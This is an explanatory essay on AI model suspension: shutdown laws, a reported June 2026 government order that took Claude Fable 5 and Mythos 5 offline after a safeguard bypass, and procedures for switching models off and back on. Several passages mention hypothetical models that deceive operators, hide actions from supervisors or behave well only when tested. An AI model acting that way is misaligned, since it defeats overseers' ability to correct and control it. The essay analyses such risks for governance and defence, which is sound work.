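California came close to passing a law that dealt directly with suspension. SB 1047, which the legislature approved in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and to have that ability before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping training and shutting down every copy of the model under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe in detail when they would carry one out.

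The bill would have required developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it didn't specify how much disruption would justify delaying a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain in it how they respond to critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A dangerous jailbreak that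 nobody has used yet would probably not count, even though a suspension could prevent the most harm at that stage.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that both laws build on the companies' own safety frameworks. If a framework doesn't require a company to withdraw a model, neither law adds that duty.

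The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require companies to show they can withdraw a model, but the commitments reported so far don't give the auditors power to order a withdrawal.

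### When a government wants the model kept on

In February 2026 the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the contract limits that barred the military from using it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic had refused to remove those limits. Officials warned that they could invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

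The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials and services and require companies to put essential defence contracts ahead of other work (Business Today, 2026). If the armed forces depended on a model that its developer wanted to suspend, the government could try to use the priority power to keep the military's service running. The company could reply that under the Act the government can decide which customer comes first but can't make the company supply a service it no longer offers to anyone. An order to keep selling the model to the public would be even harder to justify as a defence priority.

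No court has settled these questions for an AI model. Some experts told the AP that using the law this way would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that "the statute's ambiguities cut both ways" and that the answer depends on what the government demands.

The administration apparently dropped the threat within days and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Lawfare. It still planned for Anthropic to keep serving the military during a six-month transition. A department that wanted to stop using a model expected to need it for that long, so it might well resist an overnight suspension.

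### Deciding on partial evidence

Whoever can suspend a model will usually have to decide whether to do so before anyone knows how serious the danger is. In June, officials had learned of a real technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic believed the technique unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one instance and would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kahn reported that the company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

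That is a strong argument against withdrawing a model every time someone finds a jailbreak, but a weaker one against suspending it for a day or two while testers find out how broad the jailbreak is. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in calling the flaw narrow, and the government's letter to the company gave no specifics, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

The main reason to suspend a model early is that a company can restore a model but can't undo a mass-casualty attack. How much an early suspension achieves depends on how long attackers need the model. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon may get them in one evening, and switching the model off the next morning would not take them back. A criminal using the model to run a long hacking campaign needs continued access, so even a late suspension would interrupt the attack.

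A false alarm deprives users of a service for no reason and may make them take the next warning less seriously. Staff may hesitate to report a doubt if they expect the report to get the company's main product suspended. If weak evidence is enough for a suspension, a government can also more easily punish a company it dislikes, which some observers suspected in June.

Waiting to suspend a model makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. Testers can try a jailbreak on many kinds of dangerous request within hours, so a short delay may be enough to find out whether it is universal. Evidence that a model hides its actions from supervisors could take weeks to confirm, and a model that recognises tests may behave well during them, so waiting for certainty could mean leaving it on indefinitely.

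A company could reduce the harm from both errors by making its first order temporary. An officer on call could block the risky functions at once on weak evidence, and suspend the whole model if testers couldn't rule out a severe danger by a fixed deadline. The suspension would lapse after, say, three days unless people with no responsibility for revenue reviewed the evidence and renewed the order. A government could work under the same limits, provided it showed its evidence to the company or to an independent expert cleared to see it.

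## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in the Glasswing security programme. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but smaller AI models called classifiers screened its traffic. As the law professor Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

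According to Outlook Respawn (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 through thirteen channels at once, including its own API, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other firms' programming tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Developers paid $50 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model wrote, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Paid subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this change as carrying "real costs".

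### Amazon's warning and the refused request

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior administration officials. Amazon's researchers had got the model to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, according to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026). Amazon sells Claude on its cloud and stood to lose business if the model went offline, which made the warning harder to dismiss.

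Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting. The administration then asked Anthropic to take both models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and the company refused, according to a Politico report relayed by Digital Today. Officials waited about 75 minutes for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call, and three more calls followed. Amodei told them that the flaw was limited and specific and was not a full jailbreak, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

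An official told the news site Axios that talks went on for hours early on Friday without success. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) includes a harsher account of what came next from someone at Anthropic. According to this person, the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without offering further details. The two deadlines may come from different calls, or the two sides may remember the talks differently.

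Some observers who thought the evidence was weak still wanted Anthropic to agree. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that there was no real jailbreak but that the company should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He thinks the White House must be able to demand this for a good reason and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. A voluntary withdrawal might also have harmed Anthropic less, because the company could have kept its foreign staff working on the model and restored service without waiting for officials to lift a legal ban.

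Anthropic turned down a request to switch the models off voluntarily, then switched them off because the law required it. The refusal didn't break Anthropic's published policy, which no longer contained an explicit promise to withdraw a released model. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can withdraw a leading model, but not that it would choose to.

### The night of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals from using the models, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

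Outsiders recorded much of what followed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. IsDown, a service that monitors other companies' status pages, copied the notice for Claude users in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and the one for Amazon's cloud customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

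| Eastern Time, 12 June | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Axios |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Claude's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works in Claude's app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | IsDown |
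| 9:59 pm | The API starts returning an error | Willison |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and almost nine hours after the 1 pm call. Rerouting requests can take far less time. Anthropic's staff probably spent much of the evening reading the order, working out its scope and coordinating with partners. They also had some warning, because officials had been pressing for a withdrawal since at least that morning. A company that learned of a danger without warning might need longer, though a rehearsed procedure might shorten the process.

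Willison's script tested one customer's access through one channel, so it doesn't show when the last channel stopped. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 am on Saturday that requests for Fable 5 were failing. The notice didn't include the time the failures began. By Saturday afternoon, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) had reported that Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers. The global switch-off therefore took at most a day, and probably only about five hours on the main channels.

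### What customers were told and what they lost

Customers who happened to check Claude's status page had a little over an hour's warning before the API stopped accepting requests. After that, software calling Fable 5 received a "not found" error with a link to Anthropic's statement and advice to use Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best remaining model. The API didn't redirect requests to Opus automatically, so a program without its own fallback kept failing until someone changed the name of the model it called. This was disruptive, but it meant that no API user mistook a weaker model's answers for Fable's.

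Anthropic apologised, said it believed the order was a misunderstanding, and promised to restore access as soon as possible, but gave no date. Amazon told its cloud customers that they could keep using all other models "in full confidence".

Neither Anthropic's statement nor its later post on the return mentions work that was in progress. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have received the error on its next call, and how much work it lost would have depended on whether it had saved its progress.

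Subscribers lost most of the free period that Anthropic had promised. Those who had upgraded after 9 June could cancel for a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*.

Anthropic began investigating errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's access ended, and closed the incident at 10:11 pm, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The timing suggests a rush of displaced Fable users, although IsDown (2026) also lists errors on Claude models on each of the five days before the suspension. On 16 June, Opus and Sonnet models failed on about 10% of requests for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 continued at that rate for another 80 minutes (IsDown, 2026). The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes more errors across several models on 23 June. The notices don't give a cause for any of these faults, but customers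 who had followed Anthropic's advice to use Opus were exposed to them.

### Where the work went

The best public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's weekly share of the tokens in developers' requests.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
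|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week of the launch and suspension, a drop that *Quantitative Analysis* attributes mainly to the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable's price, on 16 June, four days after the suspension, and it would surely have attracted some developers even without the suspension. Anthropic's share was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before Fable's launch, and its traffic had grown from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion because OpenRouter's total was rising.

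OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI received less than 5% of their traffic, although it runs the world's most popular chatbot. These developers can change models by editing a line of code, and some evidently did so within days. Daily traffic to an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, jumped from about 63 billion tokens to 345 billion on 17 June, then fell sharply two days later as GLM-5.2 replaced it. *Quantitative Analysis* could not establish whether people or automatic routing made the switch.

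Changing supplier altogether can take a large organisation much longer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, in a separate dispute over military use. Three months later, in mid-June, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, leaving up to a third still to move (Fortune, 2026).

Fable's customers could replace it more easily because Anthropic's older models stayed available, and most had never stopped using them. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) judged the commercial damage small, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on Opus and Sonnet models. In July, after Fable had returned, Opus 4.8 still accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models among businesses using cards from the payment company Ramp, according to figures that Willison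 (2026) relayed. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that the order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth then recovered.

Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Few companies had rebuilt a product around it, retrained staff or retired the system it replaced, so customers could go back to what they had used before its release. Withdrawing a model after a year in service would be much more disruptive, and the June suspension gives little idea of how much more.

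### Was the order justified?

On 12 June, the administration had a warning from a technically capable company that Fable's safeguards had failed within days of release. Anthropic had presented those safeguards as the barrier between the public and dangerous hacking skills. Nolan reported that officials were also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. FutureSearch cites a Semafor report that officials suspected Chinese labs of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Neither account gives the underlying evidence.

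In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accuse Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the problem seriously. According to FutureSearch, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" a jailbreak and that the issue was "easily resolved". If the issue was easy to resolve, the government could have set a short deadline for a fix before cutting off every foreign user.

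A source told Axios that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the release, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Anthropic's strongest evidence came from studying Amazon's report with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

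If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep these particular abilities from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests and stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the work. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the original safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

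Officials didn't have these results on 12 June, so the published evidence could justify withdrawing the model for a few days while testers checked, but not keeping it offline for almost three weeks. Classified evidence about Chinese access might change that judgement.

The feud between Anthropic and the administration made the official explanation harder to trust. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to drop the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser quoted by Kahn, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called the result "cartoonish". He pointed out that the administration supported selling advanced AI chips to China while barring British users from an American model. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would drive Chinese-born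 researchers out of American labs.

### The conditions of return

Engineers can end an ordinary outage by repairing the fault, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the June order a legally required withdrawal "that the provider cannot fix". Customers had little idea how long the suspension would last. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central forecast for Fable's return was 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027. A business could wait out a suspension that ended in late June, but would need a replacement for one that lasted until January.

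Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the government approved its return to a group of US companies and federal agencies, numbering more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Officials could vet each of these organizations, which they couldn't do with the members of the public who used Fable 5. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

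Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but only through Anthropic's own app, API and work tools. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Cloud customers had lost the model on the same night as everyone else and waited longer to get it back.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained, with the government's help, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is much of what people wanted Fable 5 for, so the model came back somewhat less useful to customers.

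Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before release. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. A new team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and outside researchers could submit their discoveries through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Anthropic's post doesn't separate what the government required from what the company volunteered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove reported.

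Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June.

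However, it wouldn't have settled when to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't say whether these would include suspension, or what score would require one. Perez examined forty AI laws, policies and standards and found that none fully explains when a stopped system may resume, so Anthropic and the government had to work out the terms for restoring Fable 5 as they went.

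Subscribers also objected to how long their plans would include Fable 5. Anthropic at first included it in paid plans only until 7 July, for up to half of each user's weekly limit, and planned to charge separately after that. After users objected, it extended the period in short steps, eventually to 19 July, The Free Press Journal reported. From 20 July it included Fable 5 permanently in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the usage limit, and gave other paying subscribers a one-time $100 credit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out while Anthropic was still deciding what subscribers would get.

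## Switching a model off everywhere it runs, and back on

In June, Anthropic could disable Fable 5 on its own servers but had to ask Amazon to cut off customers who reached the model through Amazon's cloud. A developer can do part of a switch-off alone, but the rest depends on other companies acting quickly.

### The procedure

The way companies host models suggests seven steps.

1. List every copy and channel. The list needs each group of servers that holds the weights, each name that leads to them and each company that passes requests on. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, can give a deployment a name of their own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, so a search for the model's official name could miss some of them.
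2. Freeze new access. Engineers stop issuing keys for the model, creating deployments and starting fine-tuning jobs. They also turn off automatic scaling, which would otherwise load the weights onto more servers whenever demand rose.
3. Refuse or redirect requests. The choice of error message matters, because software commonly tries again after an "overloaded" error but gives up after "not found", the error that Anthropic's API returned in June. Foundry doesn't support the API's automatic fallback, so customers there have to build a redirect into their own software.
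4. Drain running jobs. The servers finish the requests they have already accepted, up to a deadline. A long answer may take minutes and a queued batch many hours. If each further answer could help an attacker, engineers should cut the jobs off at once.
5. Revoke keys. Cancelling a customer's key outright would also block the company's other models, so in a newest-model suspension engineers remove only the permission to call that model. Internal programs may have credentials that reach the servers without passing through the public router, and those have to go too.
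6. Confirm that traffic is zero. Engineers count the tokens the servers generate, since a count of requests at the public entrance would miss a forgotten route. They then test every channel from outside, as Willison did for one channel in June.
7. Secure the weights. Engineers unload the model so that a routing mistake can't bring it back. They keep a few encrypted copies for the people studying the fault, and log everyone who opens them.

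In an emergency, engineers would probably start by refusing requests on the busiest channels, because the danger continues while they work through the other steps. They can do that only if somebody has kept the list of channels up to date.

The channels should also close at nearly the same time. Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and another Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS, draw on separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic tells customers they can send requests to another platform when one stops working. This protects customers in an ordinary outage, but in a suspension it would move their traffic to whichever channel was still open.

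### Who holds the switch

Documentation from Anthropic and the cloud companies shows who runs Claude on most channels.

| Channel | Who runs the model | Can Anthropic cut access alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own app and API | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, as far as the documentation shows |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Apparently not |
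| Google Cloud | Google manages the service | Unclear |
| Products such as GitHub Copilot | Whoever runs the channel behind the product | Depends on that channel |
| Fine-tuned versions on Bedrock | Amazon | Apparently not |
| Classified military networks | A contractor | No |
| Anthropic's internal use | Anthropic | Yes |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude through two services. Bedrock runs entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls. AWS keeps each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This keeps customers' data away from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from logging in and unloading a dangerous model. Anthropic operates the model on the other service, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles sign-in, access permissions and billing, so Anthropic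 could stop that service itself.

In June, Amazon revoked access to Fable 5 within hours, but a government order gave it a strong reason to comply. Outsiders can't tell whether its contract would require it to act as fast if Anthropic alone judged a model dangerous.

Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service. This is true even when the model runs on Microsoft's hardware. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft still controls customers' sign-in and could presumably block their access, which would be a useful second way to enforce a suspension.

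Google Cloud is harder to classify. Customers send requests to Google's addresses, and Google Cloud describes Claude as a managed service, but neither fact shows whether Anthropic can stop the model without Google's help. IT Brief Australia reported that Google also offers a global address that sends each request to a region with free capacity. If engineers blocked the model in one region, Google's system could send the traffic to another, so the order has to cover every region at once.

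#### Products built on the model

A product such as GitHub Copilot stops getting answers from a model as soon as the channel behind it closes. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a milder case. On 16 July, a problem at a model provider caused errors for Copilot users for about four and a half hours, and the error rate peaked at 30.85%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose one.

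The product's maker still controls what its users see. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and told users that the other Claude models still worked. Some users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also lost Fable 5, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026). Vercel, a web-hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, cut off all its users' access to Fable 5 and said it didn't know "if or when" the model would return. If a developer cuts off a reseller without warning, the reseller has to explain a failure it may not understand.

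#### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, for instance to make a model write in a firm's style. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer. According to AWS, the customer can encrypt the copy with a key it manages and withdraw Amazon's access to the key at any time. Amazon can refuse to run the copy and the customer can lock it, but the original developer apparently can't do either.

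These copies are easy to overlook because they have their own names, and they may inherit whatever was wrong with the original. A suspension that covers only the official model would leave them running.

#### Classified and isolated systems

The US military runs Claude on classified networks that Anthropic can't reach. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it couldn't see into these deployments and had no "kill switch" for them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Associated Press (2026) said the filing sought to rebut the Pentagon's claim that the company was a supply-chain risk. An Anthropic executive said in a court declaration that a contractor manages the systems, which aren't connected to outside networks. The company can't install updates without permission, according to AIChief.

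Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, since the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military operations. The government would have gained by showing that Anthropic had that control, but at a hearing in the same dispute its lawyer conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way, S&P Global reported.

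If Anthropic found that a model deceived its operators, it could withdraw the model from every office worker but would still have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it, because Anthropic can't switch the model off remotely in military systems. Deception could do far more harm there than in a chat app. The lack of a remote switch is reasonable from the military's point of view, because an attacker who broke into Anthropic could also use it.

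#### The developer's own staff

A company can cut off its employees' access to the model without asking anyone, but if the danger is misuse by outsiders, it may want staff to keep using the model to study the fault. If the model itself behaves dangerously, internal use should stop before public use, because employees may give the model access to research systems that no customer can reach.

### Could OpenAI make Microsoft stop?

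Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held roughly 27% of it at the time of their October 2025 agreement. The agreement extended Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, would end in 2030 or earlier. Research excludes model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these for longer. A company with its own data centres mainly needs the weights and running code to put a model into service.

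A further deal in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but left its end date at 2032. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, although they still appear first on Microsoft's Azure in most cases. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* explains that Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models in Azure, Copilot, GitHub, Windows and its security tools. In October, Microsoft added another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to Foundry.

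Neither company's announcement mentions a right for OpenAI to recall a model for safety reasons. The closest language is in the 2025 agreement, which extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase could support an argument for suspending such a model, but OpenAI's summary doesn't define the guardrails or name anyone who would judge them. The full contract may contain a recall clause, but under the published terms OpenAI could stop its own service and has no clear right to stop Microsoft's.

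OpenAI once had more leverage because Microsoft's rights depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI. According to documents that Willison discusses, the companies had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. The 2025 agreement removed that leverage for models by letting Microsoft keep its rights to them after AGI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May that the company had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over OpenAI (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). Microsoft therefore couldn't order OpenAI to keep a model in service, but it might not need to. After OpenAI's leadership crisis in 2023, Nadella told a magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all the IP rights and all the capability", according to The American Bazaar's report on the trial.

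Microsoft would probably stop using a model that OpenAI had publicly called dangerous. Its own framework provides for pausing deployment, and it would struggle to defend itself if it kept the model running and serious harm followed. The greater risk is that it would take several days to ask for evidence and consult its lawyers. OpenAI has warned investors that changes to the partnership could damage its business, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*, so it would have reason to be cautious with Microsoft.

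OpenAI now also needs other cloud companies to cooperate. It arranged to run services on Google's cloud and chose AWS to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Each contract could require the partner to stop serving a model within, say, an hour of OpenAI's notice and to leave any dispute about the evidence until afterwards.

### Agents stopped halfway

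When the cloud platforms and GitHub Copilot lost access to Fable 5, running sessions began to fail, while new requests quietly fell back to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). On Anthropic's API, new requests failed too, so any automatic fallback probably came from the products built on the API.

In an agent, an ordinary program around the model carries out the actions the model chooses. After a suspension, that program gets an error the next time it calls the model. Actions it has already taken remain in effect, and there is no cleanup unless the developer planned for it.

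A half-finished code change is usually the easiest to repair. An agent might have renamed a function in 12 of the 30 files that use it, leaving a program that won't run. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can discard the change. If the agent was working on a separate copy, customers never see the damage.

Bookings are harder to reverse. An agent may have bought a non-refundable flight for a conference but not yet booked a hotel when the model is switched off, and its user may not notice until the hotels are full. The agent's developer can reduce this risk by having it first make the reservations that can be cancelled, then pay for those that can't.

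Payments need a reliable record. Suppose a firm's agent is paying 200 supplier invoices of €2,000 each. It checks each invoice, sends the payment and then marks the invoice as paid in the firm's accounts. The suspension takes effect after the bank accepts payment 120 but before the agent marks that invoice as paid. A replacement agent working from the accounts would pay invoice 120 again. A replacement that had no record and started from the beginning would repeat 120 payments, worth €240,000.

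The firm can avoid both errors with checkpoints, which are records of progress that the program saves outside the model. Before contacting the bank, the program records that it is about to pay invoice 120 and gives the payment a unique reference. When it restarts, it finds a payment with no recorded result, looks up the reference with the bank and confirms that the payment went through. It then marks the invoice as paid, so invoice 121 is next. The other 80 suppliers wait while the firm decides whether the fallback model checks invoices well enough.

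A safe stopping point is a moment when the work done so far is complete and consistent. The agent here reaches one after each invoice. A minute's warning would probably have let it finish the current invoice, which is a reason to give agents a short grace period when the danger comes from a few malicious customers. If the model itself is under suspicion, a grace period only gives it more time to act, so the surrounding program should finish the bookkeeping without calling the model.

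The model's notes are also less useful if the model itself is under suspicion. A fallback model that continues from a deceptive model's plan may carry out the action that prompted the suspension. Someone has to compare the notes with independent records, such as bank statements, before the work resumes.

### When the company needs the model to switch it off

An AI company's engineers may use its best model to write code, search logs and diagnose faults. If they lose it during an emergency, they have more of this work to do and do it more slowly. The suspension might also leave the company without the model's help in drafting replies to thousands of customers.

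In June, Anthropic's older models remained available, so its engineers had good substitutes. Suspending all of the company's models would leave them with none of their own. They could use a competitor's model, but that might mean sending the competitor details of an unpatched security flaw. Customers could face the same difficulty, because Anthropic recommends Claude Code for moving their software to a newer model.

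Less obvious dependencies could do more harm. Suppose a company uses its newest model to monitor other models for signs of misuse. Switching it off would stop that monitoring, and people might not notice until an alert failed to arrive. The list of copies and channels should therefore include internal systems that call the model, what each one does, and what happens when it stops.

Engineers can write and test the shutdown commands in advance, and keep instructions that people can follow without AI. An older model on separate servers could help with the investigation if it doesn't share the fault. A company should not ask a model it suspects of deception to write its own shutdown code or to judge whether its repair has worked.

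### Bringing the model back

How far people can trust a fix depends on what went wrong. In June, Anthropic had the exact technique that Amazon's researchers had used, so it could measure how often the new classifier blocked that technique. The technique was also relatively mild. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around dangerous ones, and it concluded that Amazon's technique had got only requests within this margin past the classifiers.

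A fix for a universal jailbreak would need much more testing, because it might block one version and leave many others working. People who didn't build the fix should try new versions of the jailbreak, and the company should set in advance what success rate would keep the model offline. Hidden dangerous behaviour is even harder to rule out by testing, so the company would want to find what caused it in training, remove the cause and then monitor the repaired model in limited use.

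The company can restore access in stages, first to customers it can identify and monitor, then through its own app and API, and then through channels that other firms run. Fable 5 returned in roughly this order, but one product that embeds it came back early. On 1 July, the same day Anthropic restored its own app, GitHub announced in a post that traeai reproduced that Copilot had the model again.

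Before each stage, engineers have to free servers that may now be running the fallback model and load the weights onto them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the company needs 1,000 copies, its storage system must send out 1,000 terabytes. That takes about 17 minutes at one terabyte per second, but nearly three hours at a tenth of that speed. Engineers also check that each server has the repaired version, since even a few servers with the old one could bring the danger back unnoticed.

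They then admit traffic in steps, perhaps 1% of requests, then 5%, then 25%, and go back a step if errors or safety alerts pass a set limit. This prevents waiting users and automatic retries from overwhelming the servers, as can happen when cloud services restart. It also exposes common faults before they affect many people. If the model normally handles 10 million requests an hour, the 1% stage covers 100,000, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about ten times an hour. One that occurs once in 100 million answers would take about six weeks to appear at that stage, so a smooth restart does little to rule out rare dangers.

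The repair also has to reach every channel. Fable 5's classifiers depend on keeping customers' data, so a channel that can't keep it can't offer the same protection. GitHub told Copilot users that this condition did not apply to the other Claude models. Private fine-tuned copies may need to be retrained from the repaired model, and the military would have to agree to install the repaired model on classified networks.

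## Fallback models and spare capacity

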